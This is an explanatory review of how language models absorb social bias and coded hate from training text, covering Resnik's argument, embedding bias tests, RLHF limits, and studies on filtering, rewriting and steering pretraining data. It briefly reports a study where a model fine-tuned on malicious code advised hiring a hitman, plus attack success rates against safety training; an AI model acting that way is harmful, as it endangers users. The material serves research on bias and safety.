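Resnik disagrees here with the parrot view. In Language Log's *Stochastic parrots extended*, the linguist Mark Liberman introduced an early version of Resnik's paper as an extension of ideas in Bender and colleagues' paper, and Resnik does agree with them that models absorb the prejudices in web text. But Bender and Koller held that the octopus could never work out from the form of the messages what the islanders meant. Resnik supposes that models do recover part of what lies behind the words, and regards that as the source of both their power and their bias. If a model writes "cosmopolitan elite", it has repeated a phrase on the parrot view, but on Resnik's view it may also have captured some of the resentment that led people to use the phrase.

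Some evidence suggests that more capable models absorb more of people's assumptions. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) measured how strongly models link male sex characteristics with men and female ones with women. Larger models tended to have stronger associations, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This fits Resnik's premise, but size is only a rough guide to how well a model approximates human text, and a model might learn these associations from word patterns alone.

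Resnik also explains why the associations are hard to isolate. A model compresses what it learns, so it can connect two words that never occur together if both occur with a third. *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae rarely appear in the same text, but both appear near "outnumbered" because both involve a small group facing a far larger force. The connection can also run through several intermediate words. A coded term could therefore become linked to a group if both often appeared near words such as "bankers" and "disloyal", even if no page in the training data mentioned the two together.

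### Three statements about nurses

Resnik gives three statements about nurses, all statistically true in present-day America, to show that training cannot separate good patterns from bad ones.

| Statement | Part of what "nurse" means? | Acceptable to use in judging people? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nurses are healthcare workers | Yes | Yes |
| Nurses are likely to wear blue at work | No | Yes |
| Nurses are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion | No | Often not |

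The statement about dresses is true because most nurses are women. Resnik says it would be wrong to guess from guests' clothes at a party that the women are more likely than the men to be nurses, even if statistics support the guess.

In a large sample of text, "nurse" appears far more often near "hospital" than near "theater" because of what the word means. It also appears far more often near "she" and "her" than near "he" and "his" because of how society happens to divide up jobs. Learning either pattern lowers the loss, which does not distinguish definitions from social facts. In a Maryland Today interview, *To Make Better AI, Stop Tackling Problems ‘Whack-a-Mole’-Style, UMD Researcher Says*, Resnik says that web text also links certain groups to words such as "greedy", "lazy" and "thug". A model learns these false links too, because they are common.

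Several readers of Language Log disputed the party example. Philip Taylor argued that if most women in a room of surgeons and nurses are nurses, it is reasonable to think any one of them probably is. Resnik replied in the comments that likelihood was a subtler matter. Even if members of some group default on loans more often, he wrote, a bank may not refuse a person on that basis alone. It would be relying on P(default | group) and ignoring everything else it knew about the applicant. Resnik conceded that people do this all the time with harmless traits such as wearing blue to work. A social norm makes it wrong for some groups, and one cannot tell from word frequencies which groups the norm protects.

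Dogwhistles fit the paper's scheme well, although it does not discuss them. Part of the meaning of "cosmopolitan" is being at home in many countries. The word also appears often in cocktail recipes, which is a harmless regularity, and it appears in attacks on Jewish bankers, which is a harmful one. McCready argued, for different reasons, that the hidden content of a dogwhistle is not part of its conventional meaning. If Resnik is right, nothing in pretraining makes a model treat that content differently from the rest of what it learns about the word.

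### The idea's origin in word embeddings

Resnik credits an earlier paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), with anticipating this point. It examines word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. It uses existing embeddings, with 300 numbers per word, that other researchers had computed from 840 billion tokens of web text.

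Their method adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into paired categories at speed. If people are quicker when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do, psychologists infer that they associate flowers with pleasantness. Embeddings have no reaction times, so Caliskan and colleagues used the cosine of the angle between two words' lists, which is higher for more similar words. Their Word Embedding Association Test takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. It first scores each target word w by how much closer it lies to A than to B:

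s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

It then compares the two sets of targets:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

The embeddings associated European American first names more strongly than African American ones with pleasant rather than unpleasant words. The effect size, d, was 1.41, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large and 2 is the maximum. The embeddings had also picked up accurate information from the same text. Across 50 US occupations, the closeness of an occupation's name to female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation.

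The test measures only relative association, so a high score does not mean that the less favoured group has unpleasant associations. *ML-EAT* (2024) re-examined the result for young and old people's names (d = 1.21) and found that both sets were closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones.

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan wrote in their 2016 draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, that "bias is meaning", a stronger claim than the published paper made. The computer scientist Hal Daumé objected, in a comment on Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, that gender correlates with "doctor" and "nurse" but is not part of what either word means. Bryson answered that a term's meaning is exactly the expectations people have for its use.

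Resnik's nurse example works only if Daumé is right. If meaning is nothing but expected use, there is no principled way to separate "nurses are healthcare workers" from "nurses wear dresses", and a model that treats them alike has made no mistake about the word. The disagreement also leads to different remedies. Resnik wants developers to build models whose internal representations separate a word's stable, conventional meaning from what it conveys in context. The 2016 draft recommends leaving the representation unchanged and controlling how the system acts on it, because "eliminating bias is eliminating information". Its example is a program that analyses old job advertisements to infer whether men or women held the jobs. That program needs the same stereotypes that would be harmful in a program for choosing applicants.

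### Why Resnik doubts that human feedback can solve the problem

When Resnik wrote, the main way to reduce harmful output was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or rank a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences. They then train the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

Resnik's first doubt is about the raters, who follow the developer's instructions on what counts as offensive, although the right judgement often depends on context. A remark that is unacceptable in public may be fine between members of a marginalised group. Feedback therefore replaces biases absorbed from an enormous number of writers with those of far fewer raters, and nobody has properly described either set of biases. Norms also change. Resnik notes that people in the 1930s attached a stigma to wearing glasses, and that the #MeToo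 movement took only weeks to change what Americans would say about harassment, whereas companies typically took months to release a new model. Coded hate language makes this problem worse because its users change the terms on purpose.

If developers trained a model only to maximise raters' approval, it could start producing gibberish that happened to score well. They therefore also penalise it for moving too far from the pretrained model. This penalty protects what the model learned in pretraining, including its prejudices, so developers have to balance reducing prejudice against keeping the text coherent.

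They also cannot see clearly what an adjustment has changed. Resnik cites an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write malicious computer code. When a user asked one of these models what to do about an annoying husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. The narrow training had changed unrelated behaviour, and Resnik infers that attempts to remove bias, which the paper likens to squeezing a balloon, could have equally unexpected effects. Resnik also cites Hofmann and colleagues' dialect experiments as a sign that feedback may hide prejudice without removing it.

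These are good reasons to expect feedback to be incomplete, but they do not show that it must fail. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained model limits how much training can change the model overall. It is not specific to stereotypes, and changing some of them may incur only a small penalty.

### What the argument establishes

The argument is most convincing about what models learn, because a model that missed a common prejudice would predict its training text less well.

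The claim that models cannot tell such patterns apart is less well supported. Web text contains objections to stereotypes as well as repetitions of them, and a model can learn the patterns in those objections too. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, has written that it is not clear to him that models have no way to separate facts about meanings from statistical generalisations. In the paper's closing discussion, Resnik admits to offering no proof and accepts that a model can describe the distinction when asked. But a model's answers need not match its internal representations, so Resnik asks critics for a different kind of evidence.

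Research on the internal workings of models gives Resnik some support. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) compared how two small open models handle factual gender, as in "the woman … she", and stereotypical gender, as in "the nurse … she". In one of them, Meta's Llama 3.1, the internal connections needed to predict gender from a stereotype were enough on their own to reproduce the model's full performance at predicting gender from a pronoun. Switching off the neurons most responsible for stereotypes also sharply reduced both models' accuracy on factual gender. Some overlap is expected, since both tasks end with the model producing a word such as "female". But if the models kept stereotypes largely separate from word meanings, removing the stereotypes should do less damage to factual gender.

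The argument does much less to show that a learned bias must appear in a model's output. A base model that draws words at random from its learned probabilities will show the bias about as often as people do. A chatbot with other training and instructions might not, and Resnik allows that a model can respond in less biased "or perhaps even unbiased ways" when prompted directly. Models also need some knowledge of prejudice to recognize it. For example, a moderation program that had never learned the antisemitic sense of "cosmopolitan" could not flag that use of the word.

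Early readers asked Resnik whether biased models actually harm anyone. After searching the literature and asking experts, Resnik found surprisingly few systematic studies of harm in real use, as most experiments give models hypothetical decisions. Resnik answered that society does not wait for injuries before it tests drugs or toasters. This is a fair reason for caution, but the size of the harm remains unknown. Others said that people are biased too. Resnik replied that people have long experience of recognising and countering human prejudice but very little with models, and that a model's design, unlike human nature, can be changed.

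In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) partly separated stereotypes from factual gender in several Llama models. They edited the models using a list of 219 professions that people had labelled as stereotypically male or female, along with pairs such as "king" and "queen" whose gender the edit was meant to preserve. In Llama 3, the edit reduced the influence of stereotypes on the choice between "he" and "she" by 47 per cent, but it also reduced the influence of factual gender, which is legitimate knowledge, by 37 per cent. As Resnik would expect, the method relied on people to distinguish stereotypes from facts, and nobody has a comparable list for dogwhistles that outsiders have not yet noticed.

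Resnik's conclusion applies only to models that are pretrained on a huge and largely unselected sample of human text, with no evidence from outside language, and where one pretrained model is used for every purpose. Resnik acknowledges that bias might not be inevitable if these conditions changed. Developers can choose training text more carefully, and many researchers think that this, together with better training, could correct much of the bias.

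## The view that better data and training can correct the bias

Researchers who see bias as a correctable fault want to change the text a model learns from, its later training, or the way software generates text from it. If training pushes a model towards the frequencies in its data, changing the data should change the output.

These researchers disagree about what to do with harmful text. Some would remove or rewrite it before pretraining so the model never learns it. Others would keep it so the model learns to recognise it, and then steer the model away from producing it. Experiments on both approaches mostly measure toxicity, because programs can score it easily. The experiments provide much less evidence about ordinary stereotypes and coded hate.

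### Filtering the training text

The case for acting before pretraining is that later corrections tend to be incomplete. Gehman and colleagues found that further training on clean text made a model less likely to produce abuse unprompted, but that the model could still produce it when prompted. They asked whether the effects of toxic training text can ever be fully removed from a model.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each to test how the choice of data affects them. In one set of experiments, they used Perspective API to score every page of C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, here without its usual word filter) and removed the pages that scored above a chosen threshold.

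The strictest filter removed 39 per cent of C4. It reduced the model's toxicity score from 42 to 20 on harmless prompts, and from 85 to 55 on toxic ones. Looser filters had smaller effects. Removing 24 per cent of the text reduced toxic output by 35 per cent overall, and removing 14 per cent reduced it by 24 per cent. This steady relationship is good evidence that toxic training text causes toxic output. C4's original list of "bad" words was less efficient, removing 21 per cent of the text but reducing toxic output by only 26 per cent, about as much as the classifier achieved by removing 14 per cent.

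However, when Longpre and colleagues trained each model further to recognise hateful text, those pretrained on filtered data did worse. On the hardest test, the score fell from 84 to 76 with the strictest filter. The same model was also 2.7 per cent worse at answering questions, though this may be because it had less text to learn from. In the opposite experiment, they removed the 8 per cent of pages with the least toxicity. Despite having less text to learn from, that model was better at recognising hate than one trained on everything, but its output was 16 per cent more toxic.

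Perspective API was used both to choose which pages to remove and to score the output, so the experiment shows only that filtering can reduce the kinds of abuse that Perspective detects. Any coded bias that a filter misses stays in the training data, where the model can still learn it.

Filters in ordinary use are often cruder than this one. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes most of them as simple rules that remove a small amount of harmful content, such as pages from certain addresses or pages with explicit profanity. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filters for duplicates, personal data and "not safe for work" content, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. Besides filtering, Beam's developers trained a separate model for safety and used it as one of two teachers for the final model.

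### Whose speech the filters remove

The main objection to filtering is that it also removes the speech of the people it should protect. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found this problem in detoxification, which means making an already trained model less toxic. They applied four methods to GPT-2:

- training it further on non-toxic comments;
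- adjusting its internal state as it writes, guided by a toxicity classifier;
- combining its word probabilities with those of a second, smaller model;
- generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic.

All four methods reduced toxicity. Xu and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. The classifier-guided method roughly doubled GPT-2's perplexity on harmless tweets in the English associated with white Americans. It more than quadrupled the model's perplexity on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

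Detoxification also made GPT-2 worse at handling African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Before detoxification, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in this dialect as on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. At the strongest setting of the method that used a second model, it was almost 400 times as high. That setting is extreme, but the gap widened with the strength of every method whose effect on perplexity could be measured. Human raters also found the detoxified models' continuations less fluent and less relevant when the prompt was in African American English.

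Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled examples that these methods rely on. Raters who do not know the dialect often mark it as toxic. Many abusive comments are about minorities, so a classifier also learns to associate the names of those groups with abuse. One result was that Microsoft's chatbot Zo would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

Filters meant to select high-quality text can also exclude some people's writing. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, which scores a page by how closely it resembles Wikipedia, books and popular web articles rather than a random web page. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas tended to score higher.

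Each factor had a modest effect. Doubling local house prices, for example, raised the average score by one percentage point, and all the factors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools. But the filter also failed to keep out falsehoods, since it scored unreliable news sites as highly as reliable ones. Selecting for quality does not necessarily reduce abuse either, as a similar filter made models more toxic in Longpre and colleagues' experiments.

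Newer evidence suggests that developers have not solved the problem. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 training datasets for African American English, which they call African American Language. In one dataset, only 0.007 per cent of documents contained it. Most of the 16 automated filters they tested were more likely to keep text in white mainstream English than text in African American English.

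They found that C4's word list removed about 8 per cent of all documents, but 37 per cent of those that a classifier had identified as African American English. Native speakers who checked samples of the classifier's results found features of the dialect in fewer than half, and many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The 37 per cent figure is therefore rough, but the word list also reduced the frequency of all 17 grammatical features that Deas and colleagues looked for.

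Supporters of filtering can reply that these are faults of particular filters. Xu and colleagues suggest better labelling, and Gururangan and colleagues recommend deliberately collecting text from people who are otherwise under-represented. Longpre and colleagues' comparison of the word list with the classifier suggests that a better filter can achieve the same reduction while discarding less. The reply is fair, because the evidence doesn't show that every filter must discriminate. But Deas's study, four years after Xu's, still found the problem in most of the filters it tested. A developer who says a filter has reduced bias should at least report what it removed, by dialect and by group.

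### Rewriting harmful text

Rewriting is a way to keep a page's subject while removing its abuse. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, use two models for this. They train a small model on hate speech, and ask a second, ordinary model to rewrite each abusive passage. At each step, the software lowers the probability of words that the hate-trained model favours much more than the ordinary one does. It produces several versions of the passage and keeps the one with the highest score:

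Score = λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)s

Here t is the toxicity score that the classifier Detoxify gives the new version, s is the new version's similarity in meaning to the original, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Shao and colleagues trained several existing models further on the rewritten text. For GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 42 to 18 per cent. This is a large improvement, but they also used Detoxify to score the final output, so the test could miss the same kinds of toxicity that the rewriting missed. The models had already been pretrained on ordinary web text, so the result does not show what pretraining on rewritten text alone would do.

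The scoring formula works poorly for coded language. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a sentence about the "cosmopolitan elite" has a toxicity of 0.02. The unchanged sentence scores 0.99, because its similarity to itself is 1. A version that removes the insinuation might have a toxicity of 0.01 and a similarity of 0.8, for a score of 0.90, so the software would keep the original. Shao and colleagues recognise the general problem and have a separate category for toxicity that a model still cannot identify after training.

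A more capable rewriting model might do better. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) reports that a sufficiently trained general model can rewrite toxic text without a specialised classifier. If that model can recognise coded hate language, it could remove or explain it. But it could also standardise the grammar of a dialect while keeping the meaning, so rewriting does not necessarily answer Xu and colleagues' objection.

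Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, went further by rewriting harmful pages to explain what was wrong with them. They trained a classifier on 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had rated for safety, then had a general model rewrite the moderately unsafe pages. One of these was a web page for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a bare caption and a notice inviting comments. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains lynching and racism. For the worst pages, the researchers wrote dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and articles explaining the ethics of the refusal.

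They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material, gave them the same safety training, and then trained them on school mathematics. The mathematics training matters because even harmless further training can undo safety training. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
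| --- | --- |
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Removing every unsafe page made the model less safe than leaving them all in. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model trained without unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. Their best model was also trained on unsafe passages with a special tag inserted throughout, which lets the software steer away from text that the model associates with the tag. This model complied with about 8 per cent of harmful requests. Adding the tags only after pretraining left the figure at about 30 per cent.

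These results give some support to the view that developers can correct what a model learns, but they concern whether models obey harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or harassment. A model could refuse all of these and still refer to a nurse as "she" by default. Filtering out harmful pages would not remove that association, because the sentences that teach it are individually harmless.

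*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives some evidence of a similar problem in medicine. It reports that models can generalise unsafe behaviour from safe text, and that filtering and rewriting alone did not prevent this, but adding reflections on safety to the pretraining text did. Nobody has shown that adding reflections works for stereotypes, but it is a plausible thing to try, since a reflection could describe a pattern that no single sentence reveals.

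### Why hate is harder to remove than medicine

Filtering can work extremely well when the target is a body of knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to stop models from learning medicine while leaving them able to learn biology. They removed individual medical tokens from the training data rather than whole pages. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. It predicted medical text so badly that a model trained on unfiltered text could have matched it with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, with a corresponding fraction of about one-thirtieth.

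The filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions, although Longpre and colleagues' results on toxicity might suggest the opposite. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model trained without medical words can refuse whenever it encounters unfamiliar ones, but to recognise toxicity it has to judge words it has already seen in harmless contexts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which successfully filtered out text related to biological weapons, similarly suggests that filtering can build strong safeguards against unwanted knowledge, but that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to resist it.

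Coded language is an extreme case of this difficulty. A developer could remove a slur from the training data with little loss, but removing "cosmopolitan", "bankers" and "inner city" would damage the model's knowledge of travel, finance and geography, and new codes would soon replace them. A filter therefore has to classify each use by its context. Rathi and Radford's classifier does something like this for "virus", a term in both medicine and computer security, by using the words on both sides. The surrounding text usually shows which kind of virus a writer means, but people who have read the whole of a speech like Hawley's still disagree about whether "cosmopolitan" is a code.

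### Training on 4chan and steering away from it

*Beyond the pale* leaves open whether developers should remove extremist text or keep it with proper context. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping some of it even without context. They suggest that a model with a clearer internal representation of toxicity is easier to steer away from toxic output.

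The argument depends on how models store concepts. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's internal numbers, but a model has more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1. The overlap is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. If the direction for toxicity had an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for religion, pushing the model away from toxicity would also change how it writes about religion. This could be one reason detoxified models handle words such as "Muslim" poorly.

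In a tiny model with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn, Li and colleagues found that rare patterns were the most entangled, and that entanglement fell as they added examples. They reasoned that a model trained on clean text, which has few toxic examples, might represent toxicity in a similarly entangled way.

To test this on a language model, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They trained every version on the same amount of text from C4 and added posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the total. After training, they used labelled examples to find the directions that best separated toxic from harmless text in the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. As the model generated text, they shifted the 30 heads that best separated the two away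 from toxicity.

The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 per cent 4chan text, which responded best to steering. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Loss is measured on ordinary web text, and a higher loss means worse predictions.

| Steering | Clean model: ToxiGen / RealToxicityPrompts | Clean model: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen / RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
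| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 / 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 / 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 / 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 / 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 / 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 / 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 / 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. With weak steering, the model trained on it was less toxic than the clean model and lost almost no general ability. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity on ToxiGen but raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the model typically gave the correct next token little more than half the probability it had before.

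The advantage is smaller between models with a similar loss. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 and scored 14.3 on RealToxicityPrompts. With strong steering, the clean model had a loss of 2.88 and a slightly better score of 13.3. The 4chan model still did much better on ToxiGen, scoring 8.2 against the clean model's 19.8. The benefit of toxic data therefore depends on the test and the strength of the steering.

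The method also helped with more ordinary training. When Li and colleagues trained the models on preferences between answers, the clean model scored 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts and the 4chan model 13.0. This is perhaps the most useful result for developers, who already train chatbots on preferences. The benefit was much smaller when the models were trained on example answers, with scores of 28.0 and 25.8. An automated attack that searches for prompts to make a model misbehave succeeded 46 per cent of the time against the clean model and 38.5 per cent against the 4chan model when both were strongly steered. With only 200 prompts, this difference could be due to chance.

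Too much 4chan text made steering less effective, though it still worked better than with clean data. Li and colleagues say that the 10 per cent figure suits only their small models and that other developers would have to find their own. They also kept the amount of clean text constant, so the results do not show that replacing clean text with hateful text would help.

Keeping hateful text in the pretraining data avoids the damage that filtering does to minority speech, but steering could reintroduce some of that damage. The steering directions come from labelled examples, which may contain the errors that Xu and colleagues described. Li and colleagues used OpenWebText to measure how much steering degraded the model, and Gururangan and colleagues found that this collection is dominated by mainstream news sites. The average score on that text could remain good even if the model had become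 much worse at African American English.

The model also retains what it learned from a large amount of 4chan text. This is a risk because anyone with a downloaded copy can run it without the steering or train it to undo its safety training. A developer who controls all access to a model can accept that risk more easily than one who publishes the model.

For coded language, this approach assumes that a model can learn the hidden meanings from the text kept in its training data. 4chan is a promising source, since its users invented or spread many of the codes. ToxiGen includes statements that are hateful only by implication. Probes of the model trained on 25 per cent 4chan text identified the dataset's toxic statements more accurately than probes of the clean model, but only by about one percentage point on average.

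A model that can interpret a code may still use it. If the labelled examples contain slurs and insults but no dogwhistles, the direction they define may steer the model away from slurs but not from coded terms such as "Skype" and "Yahoo". Li and colleagues' scores might not reveal this, because they too come from Perspective API.

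## How much hateful text is in training data, and why filters miss coded forms

Filtering, rewriting and steering all depend on first finding the hateful text. Estimates of how much there is range from about one document in 2,000 to one web page in 17, mainly because researchers count different things and use different detection methods. These methods find open hate much more reliably than coded hate.

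### Extremist documents in Dolma

The most detailed audit is *Beyond the pale*, which Dmitry Nikolaev and Ashley Mattheis released in August 2026. They drew a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection of about 3 trillion tokens of English text used to train the OLMo models. Most of Dolma comes from widely used sources such as Common Crawl and C4, so developers of other models have probably trained on many of the same pages.

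There is no agreed definition of extremism, so they used three:

- The British government's definition covers promoting an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights, overturn liberal democracy, or make it easier for others to do either.
- The researcher J. M. Berger defines extremism as the belief that one's own group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against another.
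- The terrorism scholar Alex Schmid lists typical traits, such as being antidemocratic, intolerant and willing to use violence.

Four language models (Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4) labeled each document yes or no for each of three definitions, and for a combined question of whether it met any of them. A consistent model should flag at least as many documents for the combined question as for any one definition. Llama failed this check, flagging 1,356 documents under Berger's definition alone but 1,262 for the combined question.

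A fifth model, GPT-4o mini, then rechecked the flagged documents. On the combined question, the four models had flagged from 390 documents (Gemma) to 1,262 (Llama), but GPT-4o mini confirmed between 217 and 280 for each. The closer agreement is somewhat reassuring, though any mistake GPT-4o mini tends to make would affect all four counts.

Finally, Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, read 30 of the documents that Gemma had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed, ten for each definition.

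| Mattheis's verdict | British government | Berger | Schmid | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremist | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Hate speech without an extremist narrative | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Makes extreme ideas seem normal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Not extremist, but a problem in training data | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Unclear without local context | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| News report | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

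Nine of the ten extremist texts were right-wing, and two of those called for violence. The other was left-wing.

Because 16 of the 30 texts were extremist or hateful, Nikolaev and Mattheis assume that about half of the confirmed documents are too. That makes roughly 100 in the sample of 200,000, or one in 2,000. At that rate, the roughly 5 billion documents in Dolma that aren't computer code would include 2.5 million extremist or hateful ones. Their published estimate is "hundreds of thousands", which allows for a tenfold overcount.

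This estimate rests on only thirty texts. If they were chosen at random, the true share of extremist or hateful documents could plausibly be from 36 to 70 per cent, or about 80 to 150 documents in the sample. The tenfold allowance easily covers that uncertainty.

Nikolaev and Mattheis had no practical way to recheck the roughly 199,000 documents that the models rejected, so they present their figure as a lower bound. If the models detect open hate more easily than coded hate, much of the coded hate will be among these unchecked documents. The audit also relied on one expert's judgement and covered one English collection, which may differ from the private data used to train commercial models.

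### Borderline texts and blocked websites

Several of the 30 texts were hard to classify. One aimed to make extreme ideas seem normal, and such texts are often written to stay within a platform's rules. Another was xenophobic and might have counted as extremist if Mattheis had known where it first appeared, which the collection did not record. Nikolaev and Mattheis warn that borderline texts like these could lead a model to produce extremist output even if developers filtered out everything explicit.

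The texts that Mattheis did classify as extremist also varied in how explicit they were. One was a chat log full of racial slurs. Another was an article promoting a book about South Africa after apartheid, which portrayed majority rule as the ruin of a civilisation and a warning to America. A list of banned words would catch the chat log but miss the article, which contained no slurs.

None of the 30 texts was jihadist, and only one news report concerned jihadist terrorism. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms may remove this material more thoroughly because official lists of banned organisations focus on jihadist groups. Its absence may also reflect which sites the crawlers visited. The sample is too small to tell, because if 5 per cent of the confirmed documents were jihadist, 30 texts chosen at random would include none about a fifth of the time.

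Blocking known extremist websites would remove only some of this material. The extremist and hateful texts that Mattheis identified each came from a different site, and most of the plainly extremist sites had only one document in the sample. Other texts came from message board comments and from sites with different purposes, including a satirical encyclopedia and an investigative archive of leaked extremist chats. Blocking a few sites would still be worthwhile, because Kiwi Farms, a forum known for coordinated harassment, had five documents in the sample.

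### Other counts

Gehman and colleagues made an early attempt to trace where toxic training text came from. OpenAI had already excluded links posted in a list of offensive Reddit communities when it collected GPT-2's training data. That data did not include web addresses, so the researchers also examined OpenWebText, an open collection built in a similar way. They found that documents from unreliable news sites were much more likely to be toxic than those from reliable ones.

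In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, another filtered collection of web text. They distinguished "toxic" pages from "topical" ones, which discuss a harmful subject without promoting it. In the hate and violence category, 0.2 per cent of Common Crawl pages were toxic, compared with 0.3 per cent in each of the filtered collections. These rates are four to six times the Dolma estimate, at least partly because the category is broader than extremism.

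The filtered collections had no less hate than Common Crawl. The slight rise may only reflect the removal of shopping pages, which increases the share of everything else. The filters seem to have worked much better on sexual content. In that category, 2.2 per cent of Common Crawl pages were toxic, compared with 0.5 per cent in C4 and 0.9 per cent in FineWeb.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) explains that C4's word list began as a way to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, so it was not designed to find hate.

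The highest estimate comes from a 2021 study by Alexandra Luccioni and Joseph Viviano, who examined about 1 per cent of the files in Common Crawl. They found hate speech on 2 to 6 per cent of pages, according to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025). That is at least 40 times the rate in Dolma. Mendu and colleagues criticise the study for relying on keywords, which cannot distinguish a page that promotes harm from one that discusses it.

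Altemir Marinas and colleagues built an index that can search whole training collections, including 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text. Their results show that keyword searches can also match harmless text. A search for a German phrase meaning "shut your face" found a page selling a mug with the phrase on it. A search of an English collection for "vaccines cause autism" found pages refuting the claim as well as pages making it.

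Ordinary political opinion is far more common than extremism. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to classify documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In Dolma 3, a later version of Dolma, 3.8 per cent of documents leaned left and 2.2 per cent leaned right. Each of the four pretraining datasets had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The true ratios may be higher, because the classifier was more likely to miss left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones.

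The data for two stages of OLMo 3's post-training contained less political material, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 4.5 to 1 in one stage and 6.3 to 1 in the other. Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in the training documents with the models' answers on eight policy issues and found an average correlation of 0.88. The correlation is strong, but it covers only eight issues and does not show that changing the data would change the answers.

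The study measured political leaning, not hate or coded language. One of its eight issues was "law and order", a phrase that Mendelsohn and colleagues list as a racist dogwhistle. The classifier labelled documents as supporting or opposing the policy, and those labels don't show whether the writer was also using the phrase as code.

### How word lists and classifiers score text

A word list flags every text that contains a listed word. A toxicity classifier gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the user chooses a threshold above which to remove text. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025), a study of 110 million messages on the social network Parler, used both methods. It counted any message containing a term from a list of slurs and epithets as hate speech. It also scored every message with the classifier Detoxify, which gave 0.84 to a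 crude insult calling someone a liar, 0.51 to "Catch them and throw them all in prison" and 0.10 to "Time to boycott Amazon".

Classifiers learn from comments that people have labelled. Modern ones take word order and context into account, but a simpler kind that adds up a weight for each word is enough to show why codes cause trouble:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁ + w₂ + …))

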